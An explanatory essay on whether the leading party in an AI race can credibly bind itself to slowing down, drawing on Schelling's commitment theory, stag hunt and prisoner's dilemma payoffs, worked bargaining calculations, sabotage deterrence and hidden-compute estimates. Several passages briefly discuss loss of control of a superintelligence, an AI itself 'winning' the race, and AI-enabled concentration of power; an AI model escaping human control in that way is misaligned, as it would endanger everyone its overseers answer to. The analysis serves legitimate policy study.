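# Can the leader in an AI race credibly bind itself to restraint?

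## What it means for the leader in a race to bind itself

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that would outdo people at most intellectual work, and some strategists expect the first country to get there to gain great power over the rest. Writers often call this contest a race. Each party gains by being ahead, but haste endangers all of them because a hurried developer has less time to make sure it can control what it builds. The leader is the party ahead in capability, a follower is a party behind it, and the lead is the gap between them, measured in capability or in months.

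A leader that takes the danger seriously may want to offer restraint. It could develop AI more slowly than it is able to, or promise not to use its advantage against its rivals. Either offer is at first only a promise, and the followers have to decide whether to rely on it, knowing that the leader may later change its mind. Economists and strategists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, usually using house sales, strikes and nuclear war as examples, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

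### Promises, threats and commitments

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) advises a bargainer who wants a rival to believe a statement to find a way to make it true, because true statements are easier to prove than false ones. In its example, a buyer would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing that he won't go higher achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller, who can see the bet, has to take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

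The bet is a commitment: an act now that removes, or makes costly, a choice one would otherwise have later. The buyer has thrown away some of his freedom and come out ahead. Schelling called this a paradox, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". (Much later Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that he hit on the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory that he had not read.)

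Threats and promises can both need commitments, though for different reasons. A country that threatens to fight if attacked needs no commitment, because it would want to fight anyway. Commitment matters when carrying out the threat would also hurt the threatener, as with a ruinous strike over a few cents. The threatener never wants to carry out such a threat, but doesn't have to if it works. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* give the American troops in Cold War Europe as an example of this kind of commitment. An invading army would have had to kill them in large numbers, and the United States could then hardly have stayed out of the war, whatever it felt about Europe.

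A promise, unlike a threat, has to be carried out when it succeeds. Once the other side has relied on it, the promiser must keep its word even though it already has what it wanted. According to Schelling, parties need promises whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. He noted that law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise to keep quiet. Both want the deal, but they may find no way to make the promise binding, because the prisoner can do as he likes once he is free.

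### Reasoning backwards

A promise is credible if keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when it falls due. We can test this by starting from the last move and working back.

Suppose a leader and a follower each have one move, with payoffs invented for illustration. The leader promises to stop if the follower slows down, and the follower moves first. If the follower keeps racing, the leader races too and each gets 1. If the follower slows down, the leader can either stop, which gives each of them 3, or keep racing, which gives the leader 4 and the follower 0. The leader gets more by racing, so it races, even if its promise was sincere. The follower can predict this. It expects 0 from slowing down and 1 from racing, so it races, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

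Now suppose the leader gives a deposit worth 2 to a third party, who returns it only if the leader stops. Pressing on would then bring the leader 4 minus 2, which is less than the 3 it gets by stopping. The follower can see that the leader will stop, so it can safely slow down. By making one of its own options worse, the leader has raised its result from 1 to 3.

The economist Reinhard Selten turned this style of reasoning into a formal test called subgame perfection, which he introduced in 1965, according to Econlib. A set of plans passes if each player's plan remains its best choice from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Mäler explained in *Award ceremony speech* that the test rules out predictions that rest on empty threats and promises, which a player would have no interest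 in carrying out. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces Selten's direct debt to Schelling to a 1964 paper in which Selten remarked that the theory of the time had simply assumed away the problem of commitment.

In practice, the deposit is the hard part. The seller in the house example could offer the holder of the bet a small sum to cancel it. Reputation can serve as the stake, but only if outsiders can see the promise and whether it was kept, and only if the promiser expects future dealings in which its reputation will matter. Nobody can check a promise to do something "as much as possible", so the parties may have to settle for a cruder measure that they can observe. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. Theory alone can't settle who can do it and how, because that depends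 on institutions.

### Two games with different temptations

In the two-move example, the leader wanted to cheat. A real leader might also want to cheat, depending on how much it thinks winning is worth. Two standard games describe the possibilities.

The better known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player gets the "reward" payoff if both cooperate and the "punishment" payoff if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the "temptation" payoff and the cooperator gets the "sucker's" payoff. From best to worst, the payoffs are temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and both end up with the punishment.

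In a stag hunt, each player gains more from mutual cooperation than from exploiting the other's cooperation. The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In Myerson's version, two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each, while an aggressive player who meets a friendly one gets 40 and leaves the other with nothing. Each player does best to match the behavior it expects from the other, so mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both stable. With these payoffs, a player should be friendly only if it thinks the chance that the other will be friendly is above two thirds. Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants play this game every day. One island is prosperous and the other poor, and they differ only in what their inhabitants expect of each other.

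Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example of an AI race in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose you lead one of two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. You think the chance of human extinction is 50% if you build it first and 60% if your rival does. If humanity survives, whoever built it first leads the world order. If both countries show restraint, which here means going slower, you think the risk falls to 10% and the resulting order lies somewhere between one you lead and one your rival leads.

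Carlsmith gives the probabilities but does not do the arithmetic that follows. Extinction counts as 0 and an order you lead counts as 1. An order the rival leads is worth *x* to you, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the shared outcome is worth the midpoint, (1 + *x*)/2.

If the rival holds back and you race, you have a 50% chance of getting 1, for an expected value of 0.5. If you hold back as well, you have a 90% chance of getting the midpoint, for an expected value of 0.45(1 + *x*). Restraint is therefore the better choice when *x* is above about 0.11, meaning that the rival's order is worth more to you than a ninth of your own.

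If the rival will race regardless, holding back gives you a 40% chance of *x*, which is worth at most 0.4, while building first is worth 0.5. Racing is still better even if you might lose, because any chance of coming first is better than none.

The table gives your payoffs for two values of *x*, assuming each side has an even chance of building first if both race.

| You | Rival | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0 |
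|---|---|---|---|
| hold back | holds back | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| race | holds back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| race | races | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| hold back | races | 0.20 | 0 |

The game is a stag hunt when *x* is 0.5 and a prisoner's dilemma when *x* is 0, which means the leader regards the rival's victory as no better than extinction. The risks are the same in both columns.

In the stag hunt, the leader does not want to cheat on a rival that has really slowed down. Its promise of restraint is like the threat to fight if attacked, in that the leader would want to carry it out anyway and only has to convince the rival of this. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader must first change its own incentives, through a penalty that outweighs the 0.05 it would gain from racing alone, and then convince the rival that it has done so. If the rival has the same temptation, Schelling's analysis of such games shows that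 one enforceable promise is enough when the other party can move first, but that both must be able to bind themselves if they move at the same time.

Only the leader knows *x*. Both types of leader gain when the rival slows down, so both have reason to say the same things. This is why theorists are interested in signals that require the sender to give something up.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also treat the race between states as a kind of stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's payoffs when its survival is at stake, but they think it may not have to. In a trust dilemma, verification (checking that others are keeping their promises) can give states the confidence they lack without changing the payoffs. They add that the checks could be far from perfect, because the more each side prefers mutual restraint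 to mutual racing, the less confidence it needs.

That holds, but it depends heavily on how dangerous the parties believe the race to be. With *x* at 0.5 in the table above, you should hold back if you think the chance that your rival will too is above roughly 46%. Katzke and Futerman's own illustration sets a much higher threshold. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Given that 10% risk, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. A state that thinks racing is fairly safe therefore needs to be nearly certain of its rival's restraint, far more so than a state that fears the race.

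Carlsmith allows that restraint could be the best choice even against a racing rival if two hurried projects bring more danger than one, though in the *x* = 0.5 column the value of a mutual race would have to drop from 0.35 to below 0.20. He also allows that some parties may not believe in the danger at all. They will race whatever anyone else does, and would not even want an agreement. In the table, a leader with *x* at 0 that thinks it is more than 90% likely to win would also be reluctant to agree, because it would prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Carlsmith objects to assuming a prisoner's dilemma from the start. In a stag hunt, a country that announces that its opponent is bound to defect may cause the opponent to do so.

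### Who promises, and what

Carlsmith's players are countries, but the leader could also be a company racing other companies. The difference lies mostly in who can make the leader keep its promises. A company is subject to a government. It can sign contracts and post deposits, and people can sue it. The government can also impose the same rules on its domestic competitors, which is why Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about regulation at home. A company that holds back alone risks losing its market to competitors, some of which may be in countries that its government's rules don't reach.

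A state stands to lose its security or independence, and it has no government above it. Treaties and inspection bodies exist, as Carlsmith says, but nothing does internationally what a national government does at home. A state can bind itself from within to some degree. Schelling's example is an American negotiator whose position Congress has fixed by law, with no time left to change it. He also suspected that democracies and dictatorships differ in how far public opinion can bind them. Such constraints may not survive a change of leadership. A state can order its companies to slow down, but a company can't order its state to do so. A company's pledge, even one it keeps, therefore gives a foreign government little evidence of what the country will do.

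The content of the promise matters as much as who makes it. A leader that promises to go slower may be doing what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", using its head start for safety work without falling behind. In that case, it can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. The leader has to keep this promise while the race is still on, so a follower that catches it cheating can speed up again. The two can also proceed in small steps, as in Schelling's example of two donors who don't trust each other and so pay their matching gifts a little at a time.

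A leader that promises not to exploit victory has to keep that promise after it has won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers such a promise from the United States, which could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, giving them less reason to attack it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, would have the United States guarantee noninterference to China once an American win is certain. By the time anyone could test such a guarantee, the leader might hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to get its way over all rivals and keep that position. The followers would then have nothing left to withhold if the leader broke its promise. This is called the power shift problem, in which a promise made today may not bind a party that later becomes much stronger, just as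 a kidnapper's prisoner who promises to keep quiet doesn't have to do so once released.

Yet if followers did believe this promise, it could raise the value they put on a world run by the leader, which a slowdown alone can't do. In a follower's own version of the table, that value is *x*. If the follower expects conquest, its *x* may be close to 0, and it faces a prisoner's dilemma. A guarantee that raised its *x* to 0.5 would turn the same race into a stag hunt, without changing any of the risks of extinction.

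## The argument that the likely winner is best placed to offer restraint

Several writers think that an offer of restraint should come from the party that expects to win. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only the leader's slowdown slows the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has built.
2. A lead is time, and the leader can spend that time on safety without losing its place.
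3. Followers who expect to lose have the most reason to accept terms.
4. Rivals can't dismiss an offer from the leader as a loser's plea for time.
5. So the likely winner is best placed to offer restraint.

The writers don't set the argument out this way, and each relies on some premises more than others. The claims about the frontier and time concern developing AI more slowly, while those about terms and pleas concern a deal with rivals, which might also cover what the winner does afterwards.

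### Spending a lead

Only the leader can delay the frontier of AI by stopping its own work, and the delay lasts only until a follower catches up. If a leader with a six-month lead stops for a year, the frontier stands still for six months and then a follower moves it forward.

The word "only" is also too strong. If a leader is hurrying because a follower is close behind, the follower can give it room to slow down by falling back. Carlsmith lists this as a possible reason for "dropping out of the race", his term for slowing or stopping even though one will fall behind.

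Burning a lead is less drastic, and it appeals to Carlsmith mainly because a single cautious developer can do it without a treaty. It also concentrates power over AI less than a collective slowdown would, because somebody has to enforce a slowdown.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a large lead would give developers time to make AI safer. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Developers might need to delay for six months in the middle of it, or move much of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it trustworthy. A country two years ahead could give up part of its lead to do this, but he thinks one only two months ahead would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race on.

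Aschenbrenner's numbers are for countries. A company may be two years ahead of foreign competitors but only weeks ahead of a domestic one. If it pauses for six months, the domestic competitor overtakes it, and the country's lead has not been used for safety. Aschenbrenner accepts this in a later chapter, *The Project*, where he writes that Western AI companies would have to coordinate to use the lead this way. He doubts they could do so while competing with each other. He also says he doesn't know whether Americans can trust the companies' promises to do what is necessary when the time comes. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily, so the government would be the one using the lead for safety.

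### Three offers from strength

The idea that a winner should bind itself predates the debate about AI. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what states do with the "windfall" of power that comes from winning a major war. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them to their disputes, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that they support. To build such an order, it has to overcome their fear that it will dominate or abandon them.

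Ikenberry argues that since 1815 winners have increasingly dealt with this fear by tying themselves and others into shared institutions. The United States went furthest, leading the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan between 1944 and 1951. A winner that does this accepts some limits on its own power in exchange for durable rules that suit it. The weaker states get institutions that, in Ikenberry's phrase, "limit the returns to power", so the harm from losing a contest is bounded and temporary.

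He also thinks a wider gap in power makes such a settlement easier. A very strong winner can give up more now in return for later gains, and weak states have more reason to want protection from the winner. If he is right, this is good evidence for the argument, because it comes from cases in which a winner actually made the offer.

Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* praises Ikenberry's work on strategic restraint but doubts his central idea, that institutions bind states. Ikenberry himself says the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible. But NATO outlived the Soviet threat that had helped hold it together, which supports his account.

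Ikenberry's theory doesn't fully apply to AI. He finds that institutions bind democracies better than other states, and China isn't a democracy. A leading state also has a selfish reason to set up rules that restrain the strong if it thinks its advantage will fade, because those rules will one day protect it. It loses that reason if it expects AI to give it permanent superiority.

Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". He considers a safety treaty between close competitors fanciful, because a few months' lead might be decisive and either side could secretly break away to get it. He counts the Washington Naval Treaty among the historical warnings. Under his deal, the United States would guarantee noninterference and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and other adversaries, which would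 in return accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries accepted limits in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology, with American military power in the background.

Aschenbrenner thinks China would accept the deal because it would know that it couldn't win and had no other option. The United States would offer it to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch attack on its AI projects. The deal is meant to keep the peace, and it comes too late to do much about the earlier haste. In his plan, the United States has to make time for safety on its own, by using up its lead.

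Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a different offer in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), two years before he argued for pacing AI development. A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, building larger systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. The most hostile states would end up isolated, and would eventually be better off taking the same bargain and giving up competing.

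Amodei calls this an "entente strategy". It includes a promise to share but not to slow down, and its terms are harder on a follower than Aschenbrenner's. Amodei hopes that democracies with superior AI could "win the information war" and provide channels of information that autocracies are technically unable to block. He imagines dissidents everywhere carrying an AI adviser as skilled as the activists who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Many people would welcome that, but the Chinese government would be one of the parties deciding whether to accept, and it might reasonably conclude that accepting the benefits would lead to its own removal. Its leaders could still value a world run by the coalition, the *x* of the earlier example, at close to 0.

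### What a lead does to the bargain

Ikenberry expects a wider gap in power to make agreement easier. A simple calculation with invented numbers, which does not come from him, Aschenbrenner or Amodei, gives a different answer.

Two sides are competing for a prize worth 1. If they agree on restraint, they can divide it in any proportion. If they race, the winner takes all of it. The probability of disaster is 0.4 if they race and 0.1 if they agree on restraint, and after a disaster neither side gets anything. The leader has a 0.8 chance of winning a race that doesn't end in disaster.

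The leader can therefore expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from racing. Under an agreement it gets its share 90% of the time, so it accepts any share of at least 0.48/0.9, or 0.53. The follower can expect only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 from racing, so it needs a share of at least 0.13 and will concede up to 0.87 to the leader. Both sides gain from any split that gives the leader between 0.53 and 0.87. If the leader takes 0.7, for instance, it can expect 0.63 and the follower can expect 0.27.

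With even odds, each side expects 0.30 from racing and needs a share of at least 0.33. The leader's share could then be anything from 0.33 to 0.67, a range that is lower than before but just as wide.

This is true in general. If the chance of disaster is *r* in a race and *a* under an agreement, the smallest shares the two sides will accept add up to (1 − *r*)/(1 − *a*), whatever their odds of winning. That leaves (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) to bargain over, which here is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33.

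| Leader's chance of winning a race | Chance that a race ends in disaster | Least the leader accepts | Most the follower concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

So being ahead gets the leader better terms but doesn't make agreement easier. The argument is right that the follower in the second row is readier to concede than the one in the first, but the leader is more demanding by the same amount. If the likely winner is the best party to make the offer, it must be because it has time to spare or because rivals find its offer more credible.

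A large lead gives the leader a good reason to be careful on its own, but a weaker reason to make concessions to anyone. A leader with time to spare may be able to go on alone fairly safely. If this cuts the danger of a race from 0.4 to 0.2, as in the last row of the table, the bargaining range shrinks to a third of its former width, because there is less disaster left to avoid. Any time the leader uses to be careful also stops counting in its favor when it bargains. If it uses up its lead until the odds are even, it can no longer ask for more than 0.67.

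The calculation assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, which real rivals may not. If each believes it has a 0.8 chance of winning, each demands at least 0.53. Together they want 1.07 of a prize worth 1, so they can't reach a deal. A lead that everyone can see would prevent this, which is probably the best reason for waiting until the result is clear, as Aschenbrenner would. But by then the dangerous part of the race may be over. Once racing on is no riskier than restraint, the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks to a single point, and the leader has nothing to gain from sharing unless the follower can still harm it.

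### Why either side might refuse

The leader has the most to lose from a disaster, though it also appears to give up the most by stopping. In the example, the 40% risk of disaster in a race lowers the leader's expected value by 0.32 and the follower's by only 0.08. By stopping, the leader forgoes an expected 0.48, four times as much as the follower.

Patell and Guest give a similar reply to people who see restraint as a concession to America's adversaries. They argue that restraint would benefit America itself, because a war with a near equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States were likely to win it. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. These replies can persuade only a leader that believes in the danger, because a leader that thinks racing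 is safe and that its rivals won't attack would see stopping as a loss.

A general halt would freeze the leader's lead, and a follower may suspect that the leader is proposing one for that reason. In the example, a freeze would give each side a share equal to its chance of winning, 0.8 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. The follower could then expect 0.18, against 0.12 from racing, so it should still agree if it accepts the figures for the danger. If it thinks the leader is exaggerating the danger, it has no reason to agree. It may also refuse because it expects to catch up. Ikenberry notes that weaker states that foresee the strongest state's decline might prefer to wait for a better deal. The leader can respond by offering the follower a larger share than its odds would justify, or by slowing down alone, which lets the follower close the gap.

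When a follower asks for a pause, it is asking for time to catch up, whatever its motives, so the leader can discount its warnings about danger. A leader that pauses alone gives something up, and its rivals can see that. But if it asks everyone to stop, it would also benefit from its own proposal, so rivals can discount its warnings too. Being ahead therefore adds much more to a leader's credibility when it pauses first than when it proposes a simultaneous halt.

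Followers also fear the leader more than they fear anyone else. Patell and Guest warn that a government that feared for its country's survival might think an attack worth the risk of nuclear war. A losing side could therefore attack instead of negotiating. In a note, Aschenbrenner likewise expects a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before that enemy's lead becomes permanent.

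On Ikenberry's account, this fear is what makes weak states want binding rules. They must still believe that the rules will bind. Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise is hardest to make when it is certain that the United States alone will get powerful AI, and more feasible while rivals are unsure of its capabilities and intentions. A deal offered once victory is clear would therefore be hardest to believe just when the followers have the most reason to accept it (the power shift problem). An earlier offer would be easier to believe, but Aschenbrenner thinks no agreement could survive while the race is still close. The argument therefore requires a period in between, when the leader is far enough ahead to have room for restraint and its rivals are still strong enough to hold it to its promise. Nobody knows whether an AI race would have such a period or how long it would last.

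A leading company attracts some of this fear because of the country it is based in. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. These writers treated the abilities of private firms as an extension of American state power. A foreign government may therefore see such a company's lead as an American lead, but not regard the company's promises as commitments by the United States.

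### Having to race first

Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, objected to the whole approach in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei. A coalition that wants to offer terms from a position of strength first has to gain that position. Amodei calls this "scaling quickly", which Tegmark says means racing. He thinks it virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety.

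He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He puts AI in the second category because he expects people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as humans, before they know how to control it. The bargaining example can represent this view if the chance of disaster in a race is raised to 0.9. A leader with a 0.8 chance of winning would then accept a share as small as 0.09, and the range of shares acceptable to both sides would cover almost nine tenths of the prize. The leader's advantage would be worth very little, so it would have no reason to delay an agreement to extend that advantage.

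Under Tegmark's alternative, each country would set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, so the plan doesn't depend on anyone's promise. Companies could develop "tool AI", his name for systems that people can control and use for specific goals, at full speed, but they could not build AGI until they could show, with numbers, that it was safe enough. Once the United States and China had separately set such standards, they would have reason to harmonize them and press other countries to follow.

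The proposal fits a stag hunt in which both governments already see the danger. It has little to offer a government that thinks it can control AGI, or one that fears its rival more than the technology. A commenter on the essay said the crux is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than authoritarian rule that lasts more or less forever. Amodei takes both dangers seriously, and calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". Another commenter objected to Tegmark's line that the only winning move is not to play, saying that the winning move is agreement, which is harder to get.

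A party already ahead has a partial answer to Tegmark. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States had a lead and just had to keep it, above all by stopping China from stealing its companies' algorithms and trained models. Better security lengthens a lead without speeding up anyone's research, so a leader could in principle gain room to slow down without racing harder. But Aschenbrenner also wanted a huge American build-up of computing power, and Amodei wanted to scale quickly. Carlsmith points out that if everyone races in the hope of gaining a lead they can later use to slow down, whoever ends up in front may not be far ahead.

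## The argument that a race cannot be restrained

Many people think the leader's offers hardly matter, because the race will go on whatever anyone promises. They believe nobody can bring about restraint, which here means developing AI more slowly.

The strongest form of the argument combines five claims. No authority can hold the racers to an agreement. A racer can cheat undetected. When one racer stops, another takes its place. Some racers don't believe in the danger, so they have no reason to stop. Inside any company or government, a person who wanted to stop would lose their job to someone who didn't. These claims need separate answers because some are truer of states than of companies, and some show only that a slowdown must eventually end.

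People who argue that an AI race cannot be restrained rely on different claims. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that it is a category error to suppose AI could decide to kill anyone, because it is mathematics and code that people own and control. He also thinks nobody could contain it, since anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers. He calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest single risk, and wants American companies to build as fast as they can.

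In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that governments may be tempted to put brakes on AI, but "our enemies won't". In a later column, he answered "Not much" when asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly, though he allowed that politics and economics would affect its exact speed.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave an official version of this argument. It recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, as Katzke and Futerman report. The race is a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction.

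### No authority above the racers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. He sees no meaningful regulation of either and thinks only financial and physical limits hold them back.

The two races lack regulation for different reasons, though. American companies do have an authority above them, the US government, which by Ferguson's account has resisted the states' attempts to regulate AI and left the matter to Congress. The government could still decide to regulate AI. Carlsmith expects that a serious domestic ban on some kinds of AI research would deter most people, as bans on chemical and biological weapons research do, although the temptation to break it would be stronger.

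No enforcer can hold states to restraint. Katzke and Futerman reply that states may not need one, because fear of the race should be enough to restrain them. They start from what advocates of racing assume, which is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a state would have to get past three barriers to win.

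One risk is war between great powers. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent because of the leader's AI project has reason to attack data centers or chip plants before the project is complete. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict small. Good security doesn't solve this, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack.

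Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to escape the danger. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide the project, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might believe they have a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to force. This is weak evidence, because players in a war game don't face the consequences of a real war.

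The next barrier is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, because rivals could match gradual progress or step in to stop it. Very fast improvement also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. If those methods failed, the state would lose control of an AI that could defeat any army, including its own.

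The last is concentration of power at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might therefore end liberal democracy in the United States, which the race was meant to protect.

The argument persuades only those who accept its assumptions, which Katzke and Futerman say they don't defend. Andreessen would dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, but he can't dismiss the risk of war on the same grounds. A rival that expects the United States to control its superintelligence perfectly still has reason to attack, because it expects to be dominated. An autocrat may not mind a concentration of power if he expects to hold it. A government that expects AI to improve gradually may only want better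 technology than its rivals, which Katzke and Futerman describe as the dominant American view in 2024. Such a government has less reason to race to superintelligence, but also less reason to sign a treaty about it.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites on the logic of arms races, replies that AI differs from a classic arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. A country gains nothing by coming first if it loses control of its system.

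Like Tegmark's idea of a suicide race, this is a good reason for both sides to want an agreement. But at the odds in Carlsmith's example, it doesn't give either side a reason to stop alone, because racing is still the best response to a rival that races.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

If fear of the race isn't enough, states might enforce an agreement themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that countries will hold back because others could sabotage any project that went too far. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, groups this proposal with a 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Both proposals outline how a threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in the idea, because restraint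 could grow out of existing rivalries and would need less coordination from above.

The earlier two-move game can show how the threat would work. In that game, cheating gives the leader 4 and the follower 0, and stopping gives each 3. Suppose the follower can answer cheating by attacking the leader's data centers. A successful attack puts both back in an even race, worth 1 to each, and a failed attack changes nothing. Any attack also has a 3% chance of starting a war in which each side loses 10, so each side's expected loss from war is 0.3.

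If half of such attacks succeed, the follower can expect 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from attacking, which is better than 0, so its threat is credible. The leader can expect 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2 from cheating, which is worse than 3, so it stops. But if better defenses cut the success rate to a quarter, the follower can expect 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 from attacking, so it won't attack, and the leader can safely cheat.

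So the defenses don't have to be very good to ruin the arrangement. Carlsmith calls it dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries failing to develop effective defenses. He suggests that parties to an agreement could build their approved data centers where others can destroy them, so that a party that cheated would lose its own. But each party would have to leave its data centers exposed even as AI gave it new ways to defend them.

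The threat also depends on how likely each side thinks a war is. If the chance of war in the example is 6% instead of 3%, the follower won't attack even when half of its attacks would succeed. Sabotage is a credible threat only while governments believe they can keep it limited, and a government that is wrong about this may start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear. A government may also attack because of a false alarm, or miss a project too small to attract attention. Companies can't use this method because they can't lawfully attack each other's data centers.

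### Hidden work and new entrants

A slowdown at the frontier would require less monitoring than Andreessen suggests when he writes that arresting the spread of AI would take a world government that monitored every computer. Carlsmith points out that developers of the most capable systems need large data centers, and that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies such as ASML and TSMC. Governments could monitor those data centers and companies without monitoring personal computers.

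Andreessen's fear of China is also in tension with his claim that AI will be everywhere, like air. If nobody can keep AI from anyone, it is hard to see how one country could dominate it. If a country can get ahead by having more chips, money or skilled people, others may be able to restrict its access to some of these. He might reply that a country dominates by spreading AI through its economy faster than others do, but then a slowdown at the frontier would matter less to who wins.

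His argument is stronger for algorithms, the methods by which developers turn computing power into capable AI. Research on them uses computing power for experiments but needs no conspicuous building. Carlsmith thinks a state could hardly be sure that a rival had no secret project of this kind. He adds that the surveillance needed to rule out such projects everywhere would be "extremely scary in itself".

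How much a hidden project could harm an agreement depends on how soon the project catches up. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leader pauses, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a little over three halvings to catch up. The table extends his calculation to the ends of the range and to a smaller project.

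| Hidden project's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

Every tenfold cut in the project's computing power adds the same delay, about 27 months at the central estimate. Stricter control of chips can therefore lengthen the delay, but not without limit. The actual delay could be longer or shorter than estimated. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but he also notes that AI systems that do research could speed up the improvement. He concludes that a large coalition could be fairly confident of a pause of a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but that hidden work on algorithms might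 defeat a pause lasting decades.

New entrants that are short of chips face the same limit, but a company's closest competitors usually have enough, so the claim that others would replace a company that stops is strongest when it stops alone. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, Elon Musk has indicated that he participates in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Every other developer can give the same reason and cite the others' participation as proof.

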